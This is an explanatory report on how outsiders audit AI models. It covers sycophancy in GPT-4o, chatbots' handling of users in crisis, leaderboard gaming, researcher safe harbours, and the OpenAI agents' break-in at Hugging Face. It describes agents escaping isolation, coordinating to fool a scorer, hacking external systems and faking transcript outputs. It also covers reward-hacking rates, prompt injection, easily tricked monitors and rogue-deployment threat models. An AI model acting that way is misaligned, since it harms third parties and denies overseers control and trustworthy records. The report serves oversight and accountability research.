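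Anthropic also released code for the J-lens and invited other researchers to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda describes his attempt to repeat the work on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda, who had an advance draft, leads a team at Google DeepMind, so he was independent of Anthropic but not of the AI industry.

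| Experiment | Anthropic's result on Claude | Nanda's result on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the item that the model has silently chosen | The model names the new item | Weak effect in the same direction |
| Tell the model to think of something while it copies a sentence | Related words appear in the J-lens | Moderate success |
| Swap an unstated step, such as "spider" for "ant" in a question about legs | The answer changes from 8 to 6 | Weak effect; swapping the answer itself worked better |
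| Swap the rhyme planned for a line of verse | The whole line changes | Failed |
| Look for the steps of mental arithmetic | They appear in the right order | Failed |

The third experiment shows why interventions need careful interpretation. Swapping "spider" for "ant" might work only because the pattern for "spider" resembles the pattern for "8". In that case, swapping the answer directly should work at least as well. On Claude, swapping the unstated step worked better in the relevant layers, which suggests the model used that step. On Qwen, it did not work better, perhaps because Nanda's questions relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris.

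Nanda found the main claims persuasive and thinks the two failures could be due to his team's mistakes or to Qwen's weaker abilities. He expects the J-lens to be good at suggesting hypotheses but to produce many false positives. He also somewhat doubts the blackmail result, because suppressing "fake" inside the model may only stop it from writing the word, which could change what it does next. Another attempt, *J-Lens*, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, but GPT-2 is so much smaller than Claude that the failure is weak evidence about either Claude or the method.

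Nanda's team needed only 25 short texts to replicate the J-lens on Qwen, and about an hour on eight high-end chips to make a rougher lens for a model with 397 billion weights. For this tool, an outsider's main obstacle is getting permission to study closed models. Nanda wants to try the J-lens on Gemini and can do so because he works at Google, whereas a university researcher would be limited to open models. Outsiders can test whether Anthropic's method works on other models, but they need access from the company to check what it found in Claude.

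### Running outsiders' code on a closed model

A lab could give outsiders this access by running their code in a secure facility, much as NDIF runs researchers' code on open models. Casper and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a 2023 call by Bucknall and Trager for "structured" access that would reveal more than commercial interfaces do.

Labs could object that outsiders might still extract the weights a little at a time, though a limit on how much data leaves the facility would slow this down. If each researcher could take out 10 megabytes a day, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 270 years. But a thousand accounts used together could do it in 100 days, so the lab would also have to check who its users were. Limits are less effective at protecting smaller secrets. A single set of activations shows how wide the model's layers are, and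 a competitor could use many of them to help train an imitation. Someone who can alter activations may also be able to disable the model's refusals.

Supporters of access could reply that a lab doesn't have to allow every experiment. NNsight sends a list of operations, which a lab could inspect before running it. The lab could also keep the raw activations on its own machines, release only summaries, and record every request. Even a narrow service might be useful, since Goyal and colleagues found that a single hidden layer provided most of the benefit in detecting lies.

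Tighter restrictions would weaken the audit. Outsiders who could read activations but not alter them couldn't run tests like the one on the rupee neurons, and often couldn't confirm their explanations. When the lab inspected the auditors' code, it would also learn what they suspected. It could then run their experiment on a different model from the one it sells. The auditors could detect this by comparing the tested model's answers with those of the public product, although filters and random variation between replies would make small differences hard to interpret.

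## What independent researchers and users have found in released models

Anyone who can buy an AI product can test it without asking its developer to run their code or approve their questions. Researchers have audited commercial systems this way for years, and users have found faults in released models that the developers' own tests missed. These outsiders have only black-box access, so they can rarely explain why a model fails. The company can close their accounts, but it doesn't choose what they test or publish.

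### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, published *Gender Shades* in 2018. They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. The standard collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so a program could score well overall and still do badly on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They sorted the photographs by sex and skin type and ran each one through all three programs.

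The programs were wrong about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but about darker-skinned women between 20.8% and 34.7% of the time. About 270 of the photographs showed darker-skinned women, so the highest rate has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points, far too small to explain the gap. A customer might have noticed individual mistakes but would have needed a labelled collection like this one to see the pattern.

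Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing*, published in 2019. They used the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, follow-up | Errors on all faces, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
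| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The three companies in the first audit had all improved greatly. Amazon and Kairos had error rates close to those of the other three before the public criticism. This suggests that bad publicity pushed companies to fix the problem. But Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier measurements for Amazon and Kairos, so those two might also have improved from a worse start. A company could also have tuned its software to do well on these particular photographs.

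Amazon disputed the result, saying that the researchers had tested facial analysis, a different function from the facial recognition it sold to the police, and that they had not used the latest version. Outside auditors often face the second objection because a company can change its product at any time and knows more than they do about what changed.

### GPT-4o and the flattery that its tests missed

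On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. Users soon posted screenshots of it praising bad ideas extravagantly, a fault that OpenAI had not been measuring. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late on 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

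The company had run automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, but also covered some high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff held long conversations, which they called "vibe checks", with the model. A small number of users also tried the update in an A/B test, in which a company gives two groups different versions and compares their reactions.

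None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch the update measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for its models discouraged it. Some of the expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the automated test results were good and the trial users liked the update, so OpenAI released it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting those results over the testers' judgment.

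The trial was also badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this reward helped make the model more agreeable. It then relied on a trial that measured, among other things, whether users gave the model a thumbs up. If people like flattery, their ratings will favor it in both the training and the trial.

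An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of possible psychosis or mania. In a trial with 10,000 users, that would be about seven people, and even a disastrous effect on all seven would barely change the average rating. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so at the same rate about 350,000 of them would have been in this group.

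An outside auditor with a ready-made test for sycophancy could probably have found the problem with a few hundred queries, since the behaviour was common. But OpenAI reserved outside red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new products, and it expected this update to be subtle. It did not announce the change in advance. OpenAI also released the update despite a warning from its own staff, so it might have overruled an outside warning too. It had not counted the staff's impressions against release, so an auditor would have needed a test result that did count.

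OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even without firm numbers, and to consider letting volunteers try some updates early. Its account is unusually frank, but it is the only source for most of what happened inside the company. Users discovered the fault from their own conversations, but could not have learned about the new training reward or the testers' doubts that way.

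### Simulated users in a mental-health crisis

Several groups have since tested how chatbots treat people who are vulnerable to this kind of agreement. They use simulated users because exposing people in crisis to a model that might harm them would be unethical, and because a simulated user can bring the same problem to every model.

A team led by Luke Nicholls of the City University of New York invented a user called Lee, who starts out curious about the idea that the world is a computer simulation and becomes delusional over 116 turns of conversation. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports that the team tested five models by talking to them as Lee. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant recognised the warning signs and tried to steer Lee towards help. Gemini 3 Pro treated his family as a threat, GPT-4o accepted his delusions, and Grok 4.1 Fast encouraged him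 when he spoke of suicide.

Nicholls argues from this contrast that the danger comes from companies' choices and isn't inherent in the technology. The results partly support him, since at least two companies had avoided the worst behaviour. But testing with one invented person, Lee, can't show how often each model fails, and a different character might have changed the ranking.

In August 2026, Transluce published a much larger evaluation, for which it ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of models that companies had released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce wrote the simulated users to have suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and designed many of them to be difficult cases. Other AI models judged each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have well-understood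 effects on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory, such as helping with fiction that may be about the user's own death.

Newer models almost never endorsed suicide, and they encouraged users to seek human support much more often. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The remaining failures often happened when the model treated a user's situation as a task, for example by helping someone write a farewell note. Axios' *Study* (2026) adds that newer models increasingly suggest support and still supply what the user asked for in the same reply. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*, Chinese models did worse overall and rarely directed users to other people.

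If Transluce divided the conversations evenly, each variant had about 650, or roughly four with each simulated user. That is plenty to establish the difference between 36% and 82%, but it could miss very rare failures. A model that endorsed suicide once in 300 conversations would have about a one in nine chance of getting through 650 without doing so. The judges can also make mistakes, and one that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would report six or seven failures for a perfect model. Transluce checked its judges against human labels and published the transcripts, so others can look for such errors.

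The evaluation relied partly on access that the public does not have. Transluce signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and published a template of them. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic. All three companies also gave Transluce special access to compare their apps with their APIs, the interfaces through which programmers send queries to a model. An outsider without any agreement could have run most of the conversations, but would have known less about whether they resembled real ones.

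Most outside researchers test a model through an API, while most people use an app with its own instructions and filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit from April 2026, found large differences between the two and concluded that automated testing through an API is not enough to assess a chatbot's effects in the real world. Transluce found that, apart from banners that point users to support services, the apps were not generally safer than the APIs. These findings are compatible, since an app could behave better than the API in some ways and worse in others. The app's extra protections therefore may not correct a fault that outsiders find through the API.

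Old models are harder to test in the form people used. GPT-4o's worst period was in the ChatGPT app, but OpenAI had since removed it from the app, so Transluce could test it only through the API. Some of the apparent improvement since GPT-4o might therefore be due to the API version lacking the app's safeguards or instructions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* used the chat interface and found ChatGPT-5 less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o, which is some evidence that the improvement is real. It also found that updated models still misbehaved substantially.

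OpenAI responded that the report "shows encouraging progress", according to Axios. Anthropic said that such reports show where its safeguards "hold up and where they can improve", and Google said Gemini "continues to improve". None of the companies announced a specific change in these statements, so it is too early to say whether the evaluation will affect them as Gender Shades seems to have affected the companies it audited.

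Transluce also has financial connections to two of the companies it tested. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, donations from OpenAI employees made up 6% of its 2025 revenue and donations from Anthropic employees made up 32%. The donations were unrestricted, and the companies paid it nothing. Readers who suspect bias can at least check the published transcripts, which is a better safeguard than disclosure alone.

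### Public trackers and traces left by agents

A single evaluation becomes outdated as companies release new models. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI security, maintains a public tracker covering 17 kinds of risk. It says it pays for the public assessments itself and controls their conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports the tracker's results on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7.

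Gray Swan also tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A buyer who looked only at reward hacking could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about Google from one who looked only at prompt injection, though the two results come from different Gemini models. Gray Swan has developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, but there is no sign in Nvidia's poor results that this work influenced the ratings.

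Outsiders can also investigate what AI agents do when no outsider is testing them, because agents that use the internet may leave publicly visible traces on websites. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists five cases that it published in September and October 2026, three of them on a blog by volunteers. The first concerned apparent hacking attempts that Transluce found on urlquery.net, a public service that opens web addresses and reports what it finds. In another, agents seem to have used aggressive methods to collect public data from US and Canadian government websites.

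Some of the agents were apparently working on public benchmarks. The volunteers found several models, including MiniMax M3, GLM 5.2 and Grok 4.5, trying to register with the EPA, the US environmental agency, and to pass checks meant to block bots. The volunteers didn't establish that any attempt succeeded. In another case, agents used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test for AI models.

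This kind of investigation can discover behaviour that a planned test would miss, since the investigators don't have to imagine it first. It also avoids the problem of models recognising a test, at least one run by the investigators. But traces are often incomplete. In the Garner case and another involving searches of historical newspapers, the volunteers could not identify the model or its operator, so they had no developer to ask for an explanation. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it knew that the agents were OpenAI's and could work from OpenAI's offices.

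Traces also can't show how common the behaviour is, because outsiders can see an agent do something strange on a public website but not on a company's private network. Five published cases could be nearly all such incidents or a tiny fraction of them.

### What 2,244 people tried at DEF CON

Organisers of public red-teaming events recruit many testers to try to find more faults. In August 2023, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and its partners ran the best-known example at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Eight developers supplied language models, and 2,244 people tried to complete 21 challenges, such as making a model give false information or treat groups of people differently. They had 17,469 conversations, and judges accepted about 2,700 (15%) as successful.

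Participants did especially well at getting models to make mathematical errors and give false information about places, often without any special technique. A model might base its answer on a false statement in the question, which could also happen to a user who simply believed the statement. The exercise showed that an attack and an honest misunderstanding can look much alike, and that filters designed to stop attackers won't catch everything that misleads ordinary users.

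The conversations were spread across 168 combinations of model and challenge, an average of 104 each. If a particular fault appeared in none of the 104, the organisers could say with 95% confidence only that it occurred in less than about 3% of such conversations. People also tried different things, so the results are a poor basis for ranking models. They are more useful as a collection of failures for researchers to study later with more careful tests.

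The event also depended on the companies agreeing to provide their models, and the organisers concealed which model was which in the published results. Readers could learn that language models had a certain weakness, but not which company needed to fix it. Gender Shades named the companies it audited, which is probably partly why their systems improved.

At an October 2024 workshop described on the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker, Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence, criticised the usual arrangement, in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". At DEF CON, outsiders did the testing and judging, but the companies still decided whether to take part.

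### Public votes on models' answers

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into a rating for each model. On the usual scale, if model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the expected chance that a voter prefers A is:

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half of the votes between them, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64%. Companies often advertise their leaderboard position, so they have a strong reason to improve it.

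*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released its Llama 4 models. Choosing the best score exaggerates a model's quality even if all the variants are equally good, because each score includes some luck. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 equal variants will score about 20 points above its true rating on average, enough to suggest that it wins 53% of votes against an equally good model.

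In practice the variants differ, so a company can also pick the one voters like most. This resembles the mistake with GPT-4o, when users' positive reactions hid a problem. A chatbot that flatters people or writes longer, more cheerful answers may win votes without being more accurate. Meta's highest-ranked version of Llama 4 was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released for download.

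The study also found that data from the site went mainly to large companies, with Google receiving an estimated 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%. A company can train its model on the questions that voters ask. In the study's experiments, this produced relative gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar questions. With a gain of that size, a model that had won 20% of its comparisons would win about 42%. Its place on the live leaderboard would not necessarily rise by as much.

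The Arena's operators disputed the findings and said that any developer could submit several models for testing. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so both sides had a stake in the dispute. The calculation above holds regardless of who is right about fairness. Even if every company could test 27 variants, the published scores would be too high, and a company that tested only one would be at a disadvantage. The simplest remedy is to publish the score of every variant.

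### What crowds notice and what they miss

Users notice faults that are common, visible within one conversation and clearly wrong to the person who sees them. GPT-4o's flattery eventually met all three conditions, at least for the users who complained. Crowds also help because they ask about things that a small team would not think of, such as a local law or a dialect.

Users are much worse at finding faults that become visible only when someone compares many cases. A woman whose loan application a model rejects can't see that it would have approved the same application from a man. Users may also not report flattery because they like it, or a convincing false answer because they believe it. Someone whose delusion a chatbot has encouraged is unlikely to report the chatbot, though relatives may do so later, when they discover the conversation.

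The people who take part are not typical users. DEF CON attracts people interested in computer security, although the organisers also brought in community-college students. Visitors to Chatbot Arena choose to spend their time comparing AI models. It is easier to recruit a more varied group for one event than for a website that depends on volunteers.

Public databases collect some of what users and journalists find. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database from May to July 2026, or about 1.6 a day for all AI systems worldwide. In the earlier example of 10 million replies a day, a fault that affected one reply in a million would alone cause 10 bad replies a day. Auditors can use the database for leads, but its totals are weak evidence of how often models fail. A rise in entries could mean that models have become more dangerous or that more people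 have learned to report problems.

### Suspended accounts and the threat of lawsuits

Researchers who test a model for dangerous behaviour often have to send the kind of requests a malicious user would. Companies' terms of service usually forbid this, and automated systems may suspend the account. The artist Reid Southen lost his account with the image generator Midjourney after he showed that it could produce near-copies of scenes from films. A suspension can end a study halfway through, and researchers may avoid subjects that they expect would get them suspended.

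Legal threats are less common but more frightening. In February 2024, OpenAI told a court that The New York Times had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products, referring to the prompts the newspaper had used to gather evidence for its copyright lawsuit. The newspaper could afford lawyers, but a doctoral student facing a similar accusation might withdraw a paper even if they expected to win. Researchers in the United States worry mainly about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and about rules against bypassing digital locks on copyrighted material.

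In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies protect researchers who test systems in good faith and follow reasonable rules for disclosing what they find. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). A company could let universities or trusted nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers an independent appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

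Researchers need both promises. The legal one protects them from lawsuits by the company, and the technical one lets them keep the accounts they need to finish their work. Neither protects them completely, because a company can't promise that a prosecutor, or a person whose private data the model reveals, won't take action.

### Where to report a flaw

Researchers who are willing to report a problem may not know whom to tell. At the workshop described on Freedom to Tinker, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, contrasted AI with ordinary software, where testers follow established rules about whom to notify and when. If he finds a vulnerability in a model's API, it may affect every company that has built a product on that API, and he has no rule for deciding which of them to contact. The same flaw may exist in other developers' models.

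*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, on which a researcher would record the affected system, how to reproduce the flaw and whom it could harm. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of a broad range of flaws and protect the people who submit them. A central body would pass each report to the other developers and businesses it might concern. Sharing reports would help most with flaws found in several models, because a company has little reason to investigate them in its competitors' products.

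Some companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults. In 2024 Anthropic began paying people who found ways around its protections against the most dangerous uses, and in 2025 OpenAI ran a similar scheme for biological risks. Google launched a dedicated AI programme in October 2025. But these programmes cover a narrow range of faults, and someone who discovered that a chatbot encouraged delusions would gain little from any of them. Google pays for security holes but tells people to report harmful answers through the ordinary feedback button. OpenAI required participants in its biological scheme to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so their findings could be used to improve the model without being made public.

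Evaluators have begun writing their own disclosure rules. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability is a reproducible problem that has a technical fix and could soon help a malicious person do harm. Transluce tells the developer about these in advance. Most problems with a model's behaviour are classed as behavioural flaws, and the policy is meant to keep Transluce free to publish its research on them. This distinction makes sense because secrecy gives a company time to close a security hole before criminals learn of it, but keeping sycophancy secret would mainly leave users unaware that they should distrust the model's praise.

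### Could bad actors claim the same protection?

Companies worry that a malicious user could claim to be a researcher, and a claim alone isn't enough to rule this out. Suppose 10,000 accounts ask a model for dangerous information in one month, and 100 of them belong to researchers. If all 100 say they are researchers, and 5% of the other 9,900 falsely say the same, the company will receive 595 claims, of which only about 17% are true.

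Checking people in advance greatly increases the share of protected accounts that belong to real researchers. If a university or nonprofit approved all 100 researchers and mistakenly approved 1% of the 495 impostors, that share would be about 95%. The company could still limit what those accounts receive, for instance by withholding the most dangerous details of an answer while confirming that the model had produced them.

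The objection is also much weaker against the legal safe harbour. A promise not to sue doesn't require a company to keep anyone's account open, and a court or the company can look at what the person did with the results. Someone who sold a model's instructions to criminals would not have acted in good faith, whatever they called themselves. The technical safe harbour is riskier because the company must decide whether to keep an account open before it knows how the user will behave.

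However, advance checks favour people at well-known institutions. Southen, an artist, and the users who complained about GPT-4o had no university to vouch for them. An appeal after suspension would serve such people better, but it would be slow, and a company that ran the appeals would be judging its own critics. A sensible arrangement might require approval only for tests of the most dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and protect everyone who tests in good faith for faults like bias, flattery or false information.

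## Reports by evaluators whom the labs invited, up to August 2026

Outsiders with ordinary accounts can test a model only after its release. They need an invitation to test it earlier or to find out what happened inside a lab. The labs have invited a few organisations since GPT-4, and their access has grown from questioning an unfinished model to reading a thousand internal records at a lab's offices.

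### GPT-4 and o3

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, to test whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire money without human help. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 reports that the model was ineffective at this in preliminary tests, but that the testers could not fine-tune it and did not have the final version. Both limits make the result less reassuring, because fine-tuning might have revealed more ability and the final version might have been more capable.

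In April 2025, METR and Transluce each tested a version of OpenAI's o3 before its release. METR gave it programming and research tasks and found that it tried to cheat the scoring in 1% to 2% of attempts, which is often enough for even a short test to detect. Transluce found that the model often claimed to have done things it had no means of doing, such as running code on its own laptop. Both groups published their findings when the model came out. There is no public evidence that either finding delayed the release.

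METR noted that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with simple software around the model, so o3 might be capable of more than it had measured. The Financial Times reported the same month that testers were being given days, when they had once had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into the testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. This is a good answer for a fixed set of tests, which a computer can run overnight, but a weaker one when testers have to notice something odd and think of a way to follow it up.

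### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. Each ran its own in-house tests through the other's API, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. All of the models were already public, so the results could not affect the decision to release them.

Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, though o3 did well. It also found some sycophancy in nearly every model from both companies. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which limited their false answers but made the models less useful.

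A rival lab has the skill and computing power that most outside evaluators lack. It has no reason to overlook the other company's faults, but it may have a reason to exaggerate them. With only two labs taking part, each also knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which could encourage both to be lenient. The choice of tests also affects the results, because a company that has used a test while developing its own model will probably do better on it than one that has never seen it.

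### METR's reviews and its Frontier Risk Report

METR has also reviewed reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. The first, published in October 2025, covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage work inside the company. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it criticised parts of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had released the model five months earlier, so the review could improve later reports but could not affect that release.

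The *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 examined the broader question of whether AI agents working inside the labs could escape their developers' control. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR tested the companies' best internal models and received private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge.

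Part of the evidence came from David Rein, a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic and looked for ways a model could get past its defences. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), agents had very broad permissions, some jobs ran on cloud computers outside the monitoring, and the monitors themselves were trivial to trick. But the models were still too bad at key steps of an escape to do meaningful damage.

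METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in the public report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which relays METR's posts. To help readers judge the effect of this, METR stated at the top of the public report that, except where the text notes otherwise, none of the companies removed information that was important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't see what was left out, but they have METR's judgment, made after seeing that material, that its conclusions would still hold.

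The report was about internal use, so no release depended on it. It was also soon out of date. It found that agents given hard tasks often broke their constraints and acted deceptively, and four months after the period it covered, OpenAI's agents did this on a much larger scale. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise for August to October 2026 and proposes that developers regularly share such evidence with METR.

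### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and an internal research model trained to be very persistent. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI linked the breach to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

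OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach. They add that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting, because California's law on frontier models defines a reportable incident narrowly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the investigators' terms.

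| Term | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, after an initial plan for two days |
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance |
| Dates covered | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July onwards |
| Records | 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board; about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and raw reasoning |
| Staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
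| The main model | No ability to query it |
| Money | No fee; free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove anything non-public except the general scope and terms |

The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. METR had proposed similar questions in a July post on how outsiders should investigate such incidents. OpenAI added the seventh question, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour.

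According to The Decoder, METR had proposed a broader investigation that would trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether OpenAI's remedies would work, and it accepted that this could take weeks or months. METR also said that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and OpenAI agreed to roughly that. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how well the company had responded.

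### What the second and third visits added

The investigators went back twice, so their report gives unusually direct evidence of how much time and data matter. On the first visit, they began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They then received about 200 more and the full message board, but most of this material arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

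On the second visit, the evaluators measured how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. They took a random sample of messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agents behind only three of the 15. With so few messages, the true share that could be traced might have been anywhere between about 4% and 48%, but METR reports that OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and found roughly 30%. The evaluators had therefore been working without about 70% of the activity they were supposed to explain.

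The investigators had asked OpenAI for a more complete set of data before their second visit. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data, saying the rest would take substantial time to assemble. After the investigators listed the gap as a limitation in their next draft, OpenAI offered them a larger set. OpenAI may simply have needed the extra days, but the prospect of the limitation being published probably helped prompt the offer.

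The third visit brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators repeated the check with 100 random messages and found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is slightly too confident, because sampling error alone would allow a true figure as low as about 95%, but coverage had certainly improved from 30%.

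The larger set also changed the findings. The investigators discovered only on their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. This became one of the report's three main conclusions. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public report would have lacked this finding and relied on records that OpenAI had selected.

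### What the outsiders found

About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI had not switched this check on, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. Instead they divided up the work of trying to get past this check, and broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

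The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them knew the attack was outside their task. A few held back from particular steps. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of warning a human and found between three and six, none of which gave a warning. They found little reasoning about deceiving humans, as opposed to deceiving automated checks, but could not rule out stronger examples.

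In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent disguised one command as another or faked a command's output. All the cases found were small trials and easy to spot. More careful falsification would be harder to find and may have been missed.

### Comparing the two reports

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, though OpenAI had seen several drafts of theirs.

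| Question | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | Mainly for clues about the scorer | To find solutions to the test |
| Did agents falsify their records? | Yes, in at least 96 transcripts | No attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes; its creators think 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into as intended | Yes; no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks |
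| Were there earlier warnings? | Almost entirely outside the scope | Yes, in May, June and early July |
| How did the behaviour arise? | Outside the scope | Training had rewarded cheating and unofficial communication |
| Would normal safeguards have helped? | Outside the scope, though filters would probably have blocked many actions | Yes; they would have flagged most of the dangerous actions |

The disagreement about motive affects what a developer should do. Keeping the answers somewhere safer would largely solve the problem if the agents wanted to steal them, but it would have made little difference if they wanted to learn how to deceive the scorer, because they already had a way to produce answers. The outsiders' explanation, that the agents wanted to learn how to deceive the scorer, fits the evidence better, since many agents were confident that their task was impossible, which would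 leave no legitimate solution to steal.

The statements about falsified records are harder to reconcile. OpenAI may have been referring to different logs from the ones it gave the investigators, or to attempts during training. Also, no grader read the transcripts in this test. But if OpenAI's monitors read the same transcripts as the investigators, they would have seen some false outputs. Neither report addresses the other's claim.

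OpenAI could add evidence about the impossible tasks that the outside evaluators couldn't. It reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the 22% that no model had ever solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one, which strongly supports the view that impossible tasks drove agents to cheat.

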